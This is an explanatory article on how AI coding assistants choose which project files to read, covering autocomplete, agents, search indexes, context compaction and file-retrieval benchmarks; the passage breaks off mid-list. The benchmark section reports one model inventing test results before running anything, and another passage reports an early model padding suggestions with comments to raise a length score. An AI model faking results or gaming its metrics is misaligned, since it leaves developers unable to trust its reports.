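# AI coding assistants in practice: project context, notebook state and the distance from autocomplete to finished software

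## Coding assistants, the files they see and the stages of a software task

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write, change or explain software. The first to reach a wide public, GitHub Copilot, appeared as a preview in June 2021 and suggested the next few words or lines while a programmer typed. As of December 2026, the leading assistants are coding agents, in which a model runs in a loop with tools to search a project's files, edit them, run commands and read the results. Users mostly argue about how much of a project is in the assistant's input when it writes code and how much of a software job it finishes.

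### What a model has to go on

A language model handles text in tokens, short chunks that are often a common word or a piece of a longer one. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The context is everything the model receives for one request, including the developer's message, standing instructions, the conversation so far, code, and the output of any tools. All of it has to fit in the window.

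A model can draw on only two sources of information about a project, its training and its context. In training, the maker adjusts the model on an enormous body of text and code before anybody uses it. That material may well include a popular public project, but it usually doesn't include a company's private code, and it doesn't include the function a developer wrote this morning. *Understand context in AI agents*, part of the manual for Microsoft's VS Code editor, says that trained knowledge "doesn't automatically include your project" and that the model can reason only over what its current context contains.

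A file can sit in the same folder as the one on screen and still be missing from the request. A correction typed into a chat affects later answers as long as it stays in the context, but it does not retrain the model, and a fresh chat normally starts without it. When a long conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, a step known as compaction, and details can be lost. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works*, the guide to its coding agent, that instructions from early in a conversation may disappear this way. It recommends putting lasting rules in a context file, a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that gives the agent information about the project at the start of each session.

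A model without the file it needs can still produce code. It may call a function that a project of this sort would probably contain, under a name that the real project does not use. File-system grounding means basing code on what the project's files actually contain. Retrieval is the work of finding the parts that a task needs and putting them in the context. Both depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and decides what enters its context. (Anthropic's word for this layer is "harness".)

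### How developers store and share code

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes the usual workflow. A project lives in a repository, which holds its code and the history of changes. A developer records a set of related changes, with a short description, as a commit, which anyone can later reverse. Developers who work in parallel each use a branch, a separate line of the code that leaves the main one alone. When the work on a branch is ready, its author submits the changes for review in a pull request. Other developers inspect them, ask for revisions and, if satisfied, merge them into the main branch. A maintainer has the final say over what enters a project. A release is a packaged version with a number and a list of changes, published for people to use.

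Data analysts and scientists often work instead in a notebook, a document of code cells that they can run one at a time and in any order. A process called the kernel executes the cells and holds their variables, which can stop matching the code in the notebook. For example, if someone runs a cell that sets a price to 10 and then deletes the cell, the kernel still holds the 10, although nothing in the notebook explains it. An assistant that reads only the notebook's text cannot recover this hidden state.

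### Three generations of tool

Demirer and colleagues sort the tools into autocomplete, sync agents and async agents. (They leave out chatbots, from which many developers copied code by hand after November 2022, because people use those on many platforms and for much besides code.)

Autocomplete suggests code at the cursor. When it announced Copilot, GitHub (2021) promised suggestions of "whole lines or entire functions", drawn from the code the developer was working on. Copilot became generally available in June 2022. The first version could use only the current file, as GitHub (2023) later acknowledged, and even in 2023 the models fast enough for autocomplete could process only about 6,000 characters at a time. Today's version also uses other files open in the editor, according to VS Code's current guide to inline suggestions. The developer accepts each suggestion, takes part of it, or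 keeps typing. Autocomplete doesn't run code, so it can't check whether its suggestions work.

The amount of code autocomplete can change has grown more slowly than the amount it can read. Since February 2025 Copilot has also offered "next edit suggestions", which propose a follow-up change near the cursor. For example, when a programmer renames a function, the tool offers to rename the call a few lines down. A year later Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, described a version that can suggest changes anywhere in the current file. Suggestions across files were still only planned.

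Sync agents, which arrived in early 2025, work alongside the developer. Claude Code, a typical one, runs in the terminal, the window where developers type commands. It can read every file in the project's folder, including uncommitted changes, edit many files at once, and run any command the developer could run. To fix failing tests, it might run them and read the errors, search for the source files involved, read and edit those files, and run the tests again. Each result is added to the context and shapes the next step. The developer can interrupt at any point.

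Async agents take a task and work alone until it is done. GitHub introduced its own on May 19, 2025, and now calls it Copilot cloud agent. A developer assigns it an issue (a written description of a bug or a wanted feature). According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent gets a temporary computing environment where it can explore the code, make changes and run automated tests. At first its work always ended in a pull request. Since the update described in GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), it can also investigate a question about the code, propose a plan for approval before writing anything, or leave its changes on a branch for the developer to review.

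Demirer and colleagues note that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work in either sync or async mode, and that the modes differ more in task size and supervision than in technology. Supervision has also been decreasing. Demirer and colleagues define a sync agent as one where the developer approves proposed changes, but recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the developer.

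### What counts as finishing a software task

A meaningful software task starts with a request and ends when someone has working software. It has seven stages: understanding the request, finding the relevant code, editing it, testing it, fitting the project's conventions, passing review, and releasing. A snippet that runs correctly by itself covers at most two of these stages. The three generations of coding assistants attempt very different shares of the task.

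| Stage | Autocomplete | Sync agent | Async agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | Infers intent from nearby code and comments | Works from a prompt; the developer can clarify along the way | Works from an issue or prompt; can propose a plan first |
| Find the relevant code | Uses the current file and open files | Searches the project | Searches the repository |
| Edit | Lines or blocks in the current file | Many files | Many files, on its own branch |
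| Test | No | Runs tests, usually on the developer's machine | Runs tests in its own environment |
| Fit conventions | Imitates nearby code | Reads instructions and existing code | Reads instructions and existing code |
| Pass review | No | Helps prepare the change; the developer answers for it | Opens a pull request and revises it on request |
| Release | No | Normally left to people | Normally left to people |

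The table shows which stages each tool attempts, not how often it gets them right. The last row is not a technical limit, since an agent with a terminal can run the command that publishes a release if its user lets it.

Demirer and colleagues use a similar chain, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases, and ask at each link whether a tool augments the developer or automates the work. A tool augments when it makes an hour of the developer's effort yield more. It partially automates when it produces the output but a person has to review it before it is useful. In their classification, autocomplete augments only the writing of code. Sync agents partially automate code and files, and augment commits and pull requests. Async agents partially or fully automate everything up to and including the pull request. They assign no tool a role in projects or releases.

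When a stage is only partly automated, its useful output is limited to what the tool produces or what the developer has time to check, whichever is smaller. If an agent writes ten changes a day and its user can properly review four, the project gains four. A faster agent would add nothing until review became quicker or the changes needed less of it. This is one reason a large increase in code written may not bring an equal increase in software released.

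### "It cannot see my other files"

Many developers have complained that coding assistants see only the current file, which was true of Copilot in 2021. The complaint has continued even though the limitation has been lifted, partly because the makers' own descriptions conflict. Anthropic still contrasts Claude Code with inline assistants "that only see the current file", while Copilot's inline suggestions now also draw on other open files. Autocomplete may still not read a closed file, but an agent can open it.

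By default, Copilot cloud agent can read only the repository in which it starts. It can change only that repository, on one branch, with at most one pull request per task and 59 minutes per session. A company that keeps its website and its payment system in separate repositories will soon reach these limits. Administrators can tell Copilot to ignore certain files, but those exclusions do not apply to the cloud agent, which can still read and edit the files.

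Within a single project, though, the trouble now lies mostly in how agents use the files they can open. An agent still has to look for the right file, keep its contents in the context through a long session, and use them when it writes. If any of these steps fails, the resulting code looks much as it would if the agent couldn't see the file.

### The tools in December 2026

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. The best-known measure of how long a task agents can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the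 human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long agents take, and when agents succeed they are usually several times faster than people. It is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

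The horizon has grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring it. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had few very long tasks and the model was already passing most of what there was. By May, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a suite with much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

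A week on this scale differs somewhat from a week of ordinary office work because the tasks in METR's earlier suite were self-contained and clearly specified, and a program could grade the results. The people who set the times were new to the code, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours; someone who knew the project would probably be quicker. Of the seven stages, such tasks cover editing and testing well but mostly skip conventions, review and release. The November update added more open-ended work, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

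The commentator Ramez Naam thinks the gap between benchmark and workplace performance is very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios cast more doubt on the extrapolations than on METR's direct measurements, and they concern research work, which is messier than most programming. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what an agent will do with an ordinary company's code.

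### Kinds of evidence

No single method covers both what a tool reads and what its users finish. Makers' documents are the best guide to what a tool can read and change, though makers have an incentive to emphasize what works. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way, show whether a particular model in a particular scaffold can do a particular kind of work. Ablation experiments test whether one component, such as a context file, makes a difference by comparing results on the same tasks with and without it. Expert review can assess whether a maintainer would accept the code, which automatic tests cannot.

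A randomised trial is the best way to learn whether a tool changes how long developers take to do given work. Researchers randomly choose which developers, or which tasks, get the tool, and then compare the two groups. Any other differences between the groups, such as in skill or motivation, should be due to chance, and the confidence interval shows how uncertain that makes the result. If a trial finds that a tool saves 12% of working time, with an interval from a 5% loss to a 29% saving, the tool could save a lot of time or slightly slow developers down. Trials are slow, however, and the tools they test may be out of date by the time the results appear. Records from repositories and firms are better for finding out how much more software people complete in ordinary work. But developers choose for themselves when to adopt a tool, often just as they are getting busy, so the analyst has to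 separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the busy period.

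## How tools choose which code to show the model: makers' documents and A/B tests

Suppose a developer is working on an online shop written in Python. The file on screen, `cart.py`, has a half-finished function that adds up the items in a customer's cart. The shop rounds money with a helper function, `normalize_amount`, which is in another file, `money.py`, and rounds half a cent up. A 25-cent sweet at half price therefore costs 13 cents. Python's built-in `round` function rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit and would give 12. The shop also rounds each line of an order before adding the lines together, which is evident only from a third file, `invoice.py`. The developer has neither `money.py` nor `invoice.py` open.

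To write this function correctly, a model needs both facts in its context. The scaffold has to supply them, or the model has to find them by searching. Makers describe in some detail how their tools do this. For a few techniques, they have also published A/B tests, in which a company gives two groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do.

### The current file and the open tabs

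The first version of Copilot could use only `cart.py`, so its model would have received some prices, some quantities and a gap where the total belongs. Most code that handles money rounds to two decimal places, so the model would probably have suggested `round(total, 2)`. That line runs without an error, but its result is occasionally off by a cent.

The 2023 limit of about 6,000 characters is roughly 150 lines of 40 characters each. Many source files are longer than that, so the software had to choose what to include. GitHub describes a series of algorithms that select snippets and comments, prioritize them, filter them and assemble what remains into a prompt, the text that the model receives.

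In *Copilot internals*, the programmer thakkarparth007 takes apart an early version of the Copilot extension and shows a real prompt. It opens with the path of the current file, followed by a snippet from a second file, formatted as a comment that begins "Compare this snippet from", and then the code before the cursor. The code after the cursor is sent separately. In this example, the snippet fills about 70% of the text before the cursor, so that part of the prompt contains more of the second file than of the one on screen.

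GitHub's name for the borrowing was "neighboring tabs". The extension looked through the other files open in the editor, provided they were in the same programming language. (This struck thakkarparth007 as odd, since plenty of projects mix languages.) It cut each file into overlapping windows of 60 lines and compared every window with the file in progress, using a measure known as Jaccard similarity:

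J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two pieces of code. The top of the fraction counts the words they share, and the bottom counts the distinct words in either. If the cart code uses *cart*, *item*, *price*, *quantity*, *total* and *discount*, and a window from an open product catalogue uses *item*, *price*, *quantity* and *stock*, they share three words out of seven and score 0.43. The extension kept only the best window from each file.

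Matching by similarity finds code that resembles what the developer is writing, which isn't always the code the developer needs. A helper function often looks nothing like the functions that call it. The body of `normalize_amount` deals with decimals and amounts and might share no words with the cart code. A lenient threshold sometimes helped in such cases. GitHub found in its tests that a very low bar for including a match gave the best suggestions, and that a poor match was better than none. So if the developer had happened to open `money.py`, the helper would have had a fair chance of reaching the model.

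Open tabs could also do harm. If the developer has `report.py` open, an old file full of calls to `round`, those calls look to the model like local precedent for the wrong function. *In-line assistance* (2023), a memo from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, calls this problem "poisoned context". Thoughtworks teams found that after they introduced a new pattern into a project, the assistant kept suggesting the old one because the open files were still full of it, and they had no good way to prevent this.

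The other big change was fill-in-the-middle. Early prompts contained only the code before the cursor. Fill-in-the-middle adds code from after the cursor and labels each part. By default, Copilot set aside about 15% of the prompt for this added code, according to thakkarparth007. If the line after the cursor in `cart.py` is `return total, discount`, the model can use it to generate code that produces both values.

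In GitHub's A/B tests, neighboring tabs raised the acceptance rate for suggestions by 5%, and fill-in-the-middle raised it by 10%. These are relative gains, so an acceptance rate of 30% would rise to 31.5% with neighboring tabs and to 33% with fill-in-the-middle.

### What an acceptance rate measures

An acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept. A higher rate is a reasonable sign that extra context made the suggestions more appealing, but it doesn't measure whether the code was right. A developer in a hurry would very likely accept `round(total, 2)`, and the faulty line would count as a success.

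thakkarparth007 found that the Copilot extension checked the code again 15 seconds, 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes after a developer accepted a suggestion. It counted the suggestion as "still in code" if the developer had changed less than about half of it, measured in words. This catches suggestions that people accept and soon rewrite, but it would miss errors discovered later, such as a rounding error that a customer reports.

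GitHub later found a different fault with acceptance rate. *The road to better completions* says the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible rate, then realized that this could wrongly favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suggestions that only finish the current word seldom annoy developers, but they don't save much work. GitHub now also counts the characters that developers accept and then keep. A newer model scored 20% higher than its predecessor on that measure, and its acceptance rate was 12% higher.

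Rewarding length in training led an early version of the newer model to pad its suggestions with comments, and GitHub had to add penalties to stop it. Before releasing a model, GitHub checks whether the suggested code builds and passes tests, but the improvements it announced were in acceptance, retention and speed, apart from a chart of scores on one public benchmark.

### Why autocomplete still reads so little

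Five years after the first preview, autocomplete still reads only files open in the editor. This is mainly because a suggestion is useful only if it appears before the developer has typed the line, which leaves a fraction of a second.

Early Copilot saved time by asking the model for no more than three suggestions, reusing earlier results where it could, and holding back requests while the developer was typing fast. Before sending a request, it ran a small statistical model over 11 clues, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score fell below 15%, it didn't send the request. GitHub's newer model cut the delay by a further 35%. An agent's search, by contrast, is too slow to run at every pause in typing. It may need dozens of round trips, one after another, between the developer's computer and the model's server, according to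 *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* by Cognition, which makes coding agents.

Autocomplete also needs a specialized model. GitHub reports that general-purpose chat models are good at writing code from a description but bad at filling a gap in existing code. They put the new code in the wrong place, repeat what comes before the cursor, or overwrite what comes after it. GitHub therefore trains its own models for autocomplete, so a better chat model doesn't automatically bring better autocomplete.

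VS Code therefore advises developers to keep a small, correct example of the pattern in an open file, and to write the import lines (which tell Python which other files a program uses) before the code that needs them. If the developer types `from money import normalize_amount` at the top of `cart.py`, autocomplete will probably use the helper. But it will have no information about the shop's line-by-line rounding unless `invoice.py` is open too.

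### Embedding indexes

Chat assistants can take a few seconds to answer, which is long enough to look something up. They usually do this with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers, or vector, that a model produces to represent a piece of text, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of "fetch user credentials" and "get authentication token", which share no words but mean nearly the same thing.

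*Semantic & agentic search*, an earlier guide to the AI code editor Cursor, describes how the editor searches a project by meaning. Cursor splits the project into chunks, such as functions and classes, uses a model to turn each chunk into a vector, and stores the vectors in a database. The same model turns the user's question into a vector, and the database returns the chunks whose vectors are nearest, often judged by the angle between them. In the guide's example, asking where the program handles authentication returns `middleware/session.ts`, even though the word "authentication" never appears in that file.

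The software may now find the helper even though its file isn't open. A request to finish the cart total and round it to whole cents should land close to `normalize_amount`, even though the name doesn't mention rounding. It will also land close to irrelevant code, perhaps a function that rounds parcel weights. If the helper is included, the model will probably write `normalize_amount(total)`, which rounds the total when each price should be rounded before adding. Two half-price sweets should cost 13 cents each, or 26 cents, but rounding the total once gives 25. The chunk that would show when to round is in `invoice.py`, which has little to do with carts and may rank too low for the software to fetch. The database compares each chunk with the question separately, so it doesn't account for links between chunks.

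Early systems tried to fill this gap with other tools. When VS Code (2023) introduced a chat assistant that could answer questions about a whole project, it first searched the code by meaning, then ran an ordinary text search to pick up recent changes on the developer's own machine. The editor's built-in language support then supplied details such as each function's parameters. The software ranked, trimmed and summarized the results before sending them to the model, which could not choose what it received or request more.

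An index can also fall behind the code. If the developer renamed `normalize_amount` an hour ago and the index still holds the old version, the model may call a function that no longer exists. The delay is fairly short when indexing works properly. Cursor's index checked for changed files every five minutes. GitHub's *Repository indexing* says that the first index of a large repository can take up to 60 seconds, and that later updates usually arrive within seconds of starting a new conversation. But GitHub's index covers code on GitHub, so work that exists only on the developer's machine may need a separate upload. VS Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* says that if company policy blocks these uploads, results can be incomplete or out of date for local changes.

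### Agentic search

A coding agent runs its own searches for code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's Codex. The model's main tool is a shell, which runs commands on the computer. The software adds each command's output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message instead of requesting another command.

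Copilot's agents have a similar set of tools in VS Code. They can search by meaning, search for exact text, find files by name, list a folder, open a file, and find where else the project uses a given function. The exact-text tool is called grep, after an old Unix program.

With the shopping cart, a good run might go like this:

1. The agent opens `cart.py` and finds no rounding function in it.
2. It lists the project's folder and notices a file named `money.py`.
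3. It opens `money.py` and finds `normalize_amount`.
4. It searches for other places that use `normalize_amount`, and gets a match in `invoice.py`.
5. It opens `invoice.py` and sees that the shop rounds each line before adding.
6. It edits `cart.py` to do the same and runs the tests.

A single index lookup can't do step four, because the agent didn't know what to search for until it had finished step three. File names helped as well. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out that folder structure, naming conventions and timestamps give an agent hints about what matters. The agent also reads the current files, so a stale index can't mislead it.

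The agent can also stop searching too soon. Suppose it starts with a text search for `round(` instead of listing the folder. It finds many matches in the old `report.py`, takes them for the house style and writes `round(total, 2)`, the same mistake that autocomplete made in 2021. The search misses the existing rounding helper because its body contains `ROUND_HALF_UP`, not `round(`. Or the agent finds nothing suitable and writes a second helper. Cursor's older guide recommended asking the agent to show existing patterns before adding new ones, to prevent such duplicates. If the shop has a test with a half-cent price, the agent will probably see the failure and search again. Without one, the agent gets no sign that it missed a file. According to VS Code's documentation, its search "doesn't guarantee that every relevant file is found."

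Even successful searches have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that exploring a project this way is slower than looking things up in an index, and that an agent can waste context on dead ends. Cognition, which sells a faster alternative, says that agents read tens of thousands of tokens of irrelevant material before they reach the code they need, and that this makes their answers worse. The irrelevant material also tends to stay in the prompt. Codex, for example, normally adds to the end of its prompt and leaves the earlier part unchanged so that the server can reuse the computation it has already done on that part.

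Some tools now hand the searching to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. According to Anthropic, a subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens or more and often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. Cursor's current guide, *Search*, describes one that uses a faster model and runs many searches at once. This keeps the main agent's context uncluttered, but that agent then works from a description of `invoice.py` instead of the code itself. A summary such as "uses normalize_amount for rounding" would omit that each line is rounded.

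### Does an agent still need an index?

In 2026, two of the leading makers took opposite approaches to choosing which code to show the model. In March, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) announced that its agent could now search by meaning as well as by exact text. GitHub reported that the agent finished tasks in 2% less time, with no change in quality. It doesn't give the number of tasks or explain how it judged quality, and both would matter for an effect this small.

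Cursor had strongly advocated embedding indexes, and in November 2025 it reported that search by meaning made its agent 12.5% more accurate in a test of answering questions about code. An A/B test with real users showed much smaller effects. According to ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025), users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code overall, and 2.6% more in large projects. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, adds in its analysis of the same test that "large" meant at least 1,000 files, and that users sent 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-up messages when Cursor switched the feature off. It also points out that many requests don't need a search by meaning, so a small overall effect could hide a larger one on the requests that do. The published averages don't show how large that effect might be.

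By the following summer Cursor was phasing out its index by meaning in favor of a fast text search named Instant Grep, as a staff member confirmed in *Delete index button disappeared*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a version built on July 23, 2026. When a user, Alphayellowcat, asked why in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, the staff replied that models had become so good at text search that the older method no longer helped in a meaningful way. Instant Grep also keeps an index, but it covers the text itself and stays on the developer's machine. It takes up about half as much space as the code and starts from the last commit, with the developer's newer edits layered on top. Cursor no longer has to compute embeddings of customers' code or store them on its servers, which some companies will have welcomed regardless of the effect on search results.

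Another user in the thread objected that text search needs a word to start from. Someone who asks where the shop handles "DTC ship updates" (presumably direct-to-consumer shipping) may not know that the relevant code is called `ShippedProcessor`. The agent can guess, but guessing takes time and fails more often in projects with inconsistent names. Cursor replied that the agent tries several likely words at once, lists folders and reads files to narrow the search.

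That's plausible for the models of 2026, and the small gains GitHub and Cursor measured suggest that neither choice makes much difference to the average request. But the user's objection was about unusual requests in badly named projects, and Cursor gave no figures for those.

### What each method misses

The shopping cart is a simple case because the code that needs the helper could call it by name. Many programs are less direct. For example, a shop that sells in several countries might list the rounding function for each currency in a settings file and pick the function while the program runs. A search for uses of `normalize_amount` would then find one line in the settings file and nothing in the code that does the rounding.

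Other files are missing because someone chose to exclude them. Most projects have a file named `.gitignore`, which lists what the version-control program git should leave out, typically logs and files that other programs generate. In VS Code, the agent's text search and the index by meaning both skip everything on that list, along with anything the user hides through the editor's settings. This saves room for code, because every match from a text search goes into the context, even if the agent never opens the file, and one big log can crowd out a lot of code. But if a build script generates `money.py` and git ignores it, the agent's searches will find nothing in it. VS Code then tells the agent that the pattern may be in an excluded file. The exclusion doesn't apply while the developer has the file open.

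| Problem | Open tabs | Embedding index | Agent with text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper has an unexpected name | Can find it, if its file is open | Often finds it by meaning | Has to guess a word that appears in the file |
| The developer gives the exact name | Can find it, if its file is open | May rank similar code higher | Finds it quickly |
| The program picks the function while it runs | Misses the link | Usually misses the link | Has to find the settings file and follow it |
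| Someone renamed the function minutes ago | Has the current text, if its file is open | May return the old version | Reads the current version |
| Git ignores the file | Can use it, if the developer opens it | Skips it | Skips it in searches, but can open it by its path |

Developers can avoid most of these problems by naming the file in the request, as VS Code's documentation recommends when they know that a file matters. This is worth doing even if the file is already open, because VS Code includes the active file in a request only if a setting allows it, and that setting is off by default in its window for managing agents. The 2022 habit of opening a file so that Copilot would use it may therefore have no effect on an agent.

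### What a long session loses

Suppose the agent does everything right. It reads `money.py` and `invoice.py`, fixes the cart, and then spends the afternoon rebuilding the checkout pages. Eventually the software has to compact the conversation.

In Claude Code, the model writes the summary. Anthropic says the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and leaves out repetitive tool output. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, Claude Code then picks up to five files that the agent has read or edited in the session, starting with the most recently modified, and gives the model their text again. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its path.

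This rule can drop helper functions that the agent still needs. The agent read `money.py` but had no reason to change it, so after an afternoon of edits to the checkout pages, at least five other files will be more recent. The helper's text then drops out of the context, leaving only what the summary kept about rounding. Anthropic acknowledges that the importance of a lost detail may become clear only later. The agent can always open `money.py` again, but it has to recognize that it needs to. When it writes the refund function, it might use `normalize_amount` on the total or go back to `round`.

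A larger context window delays the problem. Many of Anthropic's current models can take in a million tokens, and a developer can set Claude Code to compact earlier or later, or tell it what to focus on in the summary. But Anthropic warns that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, an effect called context rot. It attributes this partly to the way models relate every token to every other. A context of n tokens has n² pairs, so going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 increases the number of pairs from a million to ten billion. Anthropic wrote this around the launch of Claude Sonnet 4.5, several generations ago, and newer models may well perform better.

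Early versions of Codex summarized the conversation in writing when the user requested it. Now, when the conversation passes a set length, Codex automatically replaces it with a shorter list of items from OpenAI's server. Bolin says one of these items preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation in encrypted form, so a developer can't read it to check whether the rule about rounding each line is still there.

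## Do agents find and use the right files? Benchmarks that track what is read

An agent with the online shop's entire codebase on disk can still get the cart function wrong in three ways. It may never open `invoice.py`, the file that shows how the shop rounds. It may open `invoice.py` along with thirty other files, so that the ten useful lines sit among several thousand irrelevant ones. Or it may read `invoice.py` and write `round(total, 2)` anyway. Each failure needs a different remedy. A better search tool, for example, would help an agent that never opened the file but not one that read and ignored it.

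Running the finished code doesn't show which of these failures occurred. In 2026 several research groups built benchmarks that log what an agent opens and compare the log with the code the task required.

### From completing a line to finding the file

Researchers first studied the use of code from other files as an autocomplete problem. In 2023 CrossCodeEval tested models on lines that they could not complete correctly from the current file alone, and RepoBench scored both the search for relevant code in a repository and the completion that followed. RepoCoder, a method from the same year, searched the repository, drafted the missing code, and searched again using the draft. Adding relevant code from other files made completions clearly more accurate, though the models of the time still got many wrong.

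These tests gave the model the location to write in. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) contrasts this with an agent's job, which includes working out which files to read before editing anything.

### How ContextBench marks the code that a fix needs

*ContextBench* (February 2026) covers 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Each task is a real issue, with tests that show whether a fix works. The researchers pooled 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and removed duplicates. They then kept the difficult tasks, meaning those that few agents had solved or whose accepted fixes touched many files or distant parts of a project. Scores are therefore probably lower than agents would get on an ordinary mix of bugs.

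For each task, experienced developers marked the gold context, the code they judged necessary for the fix. They started from the project's accepted fix and traced the functions it called, the classes it built on and the data it used. Each issue took about 40 minutes on average. The researchers then gave GPT-5 only the marked code from the repository and let it try five times. If any attempt passed the tests, they treated the marked code as sufficient, and a second developer cut whatever looked redundant. If every attempt failed, two more developers marked the task independently, and all three agreed on a final version. The gold context averages about four files and 460 lines per task.

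During each run, software logged which files and lines the agent opened. Before submitting its fix, the agent had to list the code it considered essential.

The scores rest on two fractions. Suppose a fix needs 100 lines, and an agent reads 300 lines that include 60 of them. Recall is the share of the needed code that the agent read, here 60/100 = 0.6. Precision is the share of the code it read that it needed, here 60/300 = 0.2. The F1 score combines the two and stays low if either is low:

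F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (2 × 0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.3

ContextBench calculates recall and precision for files, blocks such as functions and classes, and lines. An agent could get perfect recall by reading the whole repository, but its precision would be close to zero. The main scores apply to the agent's final list, not to everything in the log, so they reflect both whether the agent found the code and whether it recognized that the code matters.

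### What four models found

The researchers tested four models on a 500-task subset. All four worked in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model little more than a shell. (The last column, the usage drop, comes up again below.)

| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks solved | Usage drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 47% | 0.18 |
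| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 53% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 36% | 0.43 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 40% | 0.44 |

Most of the files the models listed were ones they needed, but they were worse at selecting code within those files, either listing a lot of irrelevant code or leaving out much of what mattered. GPT-5 read about 119 lines at a time and stopped after about six steps, and about 70% of the lines it listed were outside the gold context. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed code more selectively but missed more than two-thirds of the needed lines. All four models had line-level F1 scores between 0.31 and 0.34, so F1 alone does not show this difference.

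Devstral 2's results call for some caution. It sometimes wrote an entire solution, complete with invented test results, before the scaffold had run anything. In one reply, the scaffold counted 107 actions instead of the expected one. The researchers also suspect that some of the tasks may have been in Devstral 2's training data.

They also examined individual failures. In one task from Django, a web framework written in Python, the issue described a clash between database table names. A scaffold called Agentless fetched ten files, half of them about database models, but never opened the file containing the checks that produced the error, so all its later work was in the wrong place.

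OpenHands, another scaffold, came closer with a different Django bug. It searched for a function that exists only in the code for MySQL databases, found it, and fixed that code. The bug also affected SQLite and Oracle. OpenHands had listed the folders for both and reproduced the bug in SQLite, but it didn't open that code. A third scaffold, Prometheus, found the right class in a different project but read only two of its methods. It missed the one that sets up a new object, passed in the wrong type of data, and broke 26 tests.

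### Do elaborate scaffolds find more?

ContextBench also compares five scaffolds, all using GPT-5.

| Scaffold | How it finds code | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell commands | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 47% |
| Agentless | Embeddings | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 45% |
| SWE-agent | Special tools for browsing files | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 49% |
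| OpenHands | Special tools for browsing files | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 49% |
| Prometheus | A graph of links within the repository | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 51% |

GPT-5 listed more of the needed lines when it had only shell commands than it did with any other scaffold, and only Agentless was more precise. The researchers concluded that the other designs may be over-engineered for finding code. This fits Cursor's decision to replace its semantic index with fast text search.

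But mini-SWE-agent also solved fewer tasks than three of the other four. It solved 20 fewer of the 500 tasks than Prometheus, though luck could account for some of that gap. The scaffolds with the least precise lists solved the most tasks, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that irrelevant code hurts performance. Perhaps the extra reading helped in ways the gold context doesn't capture, or perhaps these scaffolds were better at something else, such as testing their fixes.

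### When the right file doesn't look like the request

ContextBench's tasks all begin with a written issue. Qin and Xie's benchmark, from July 2026, has 427 samples from other moments in a developer's work, across 25 repositories:

- In 106 samples, the starting point is a description of a code change, and the search has to find the tests that go with it.
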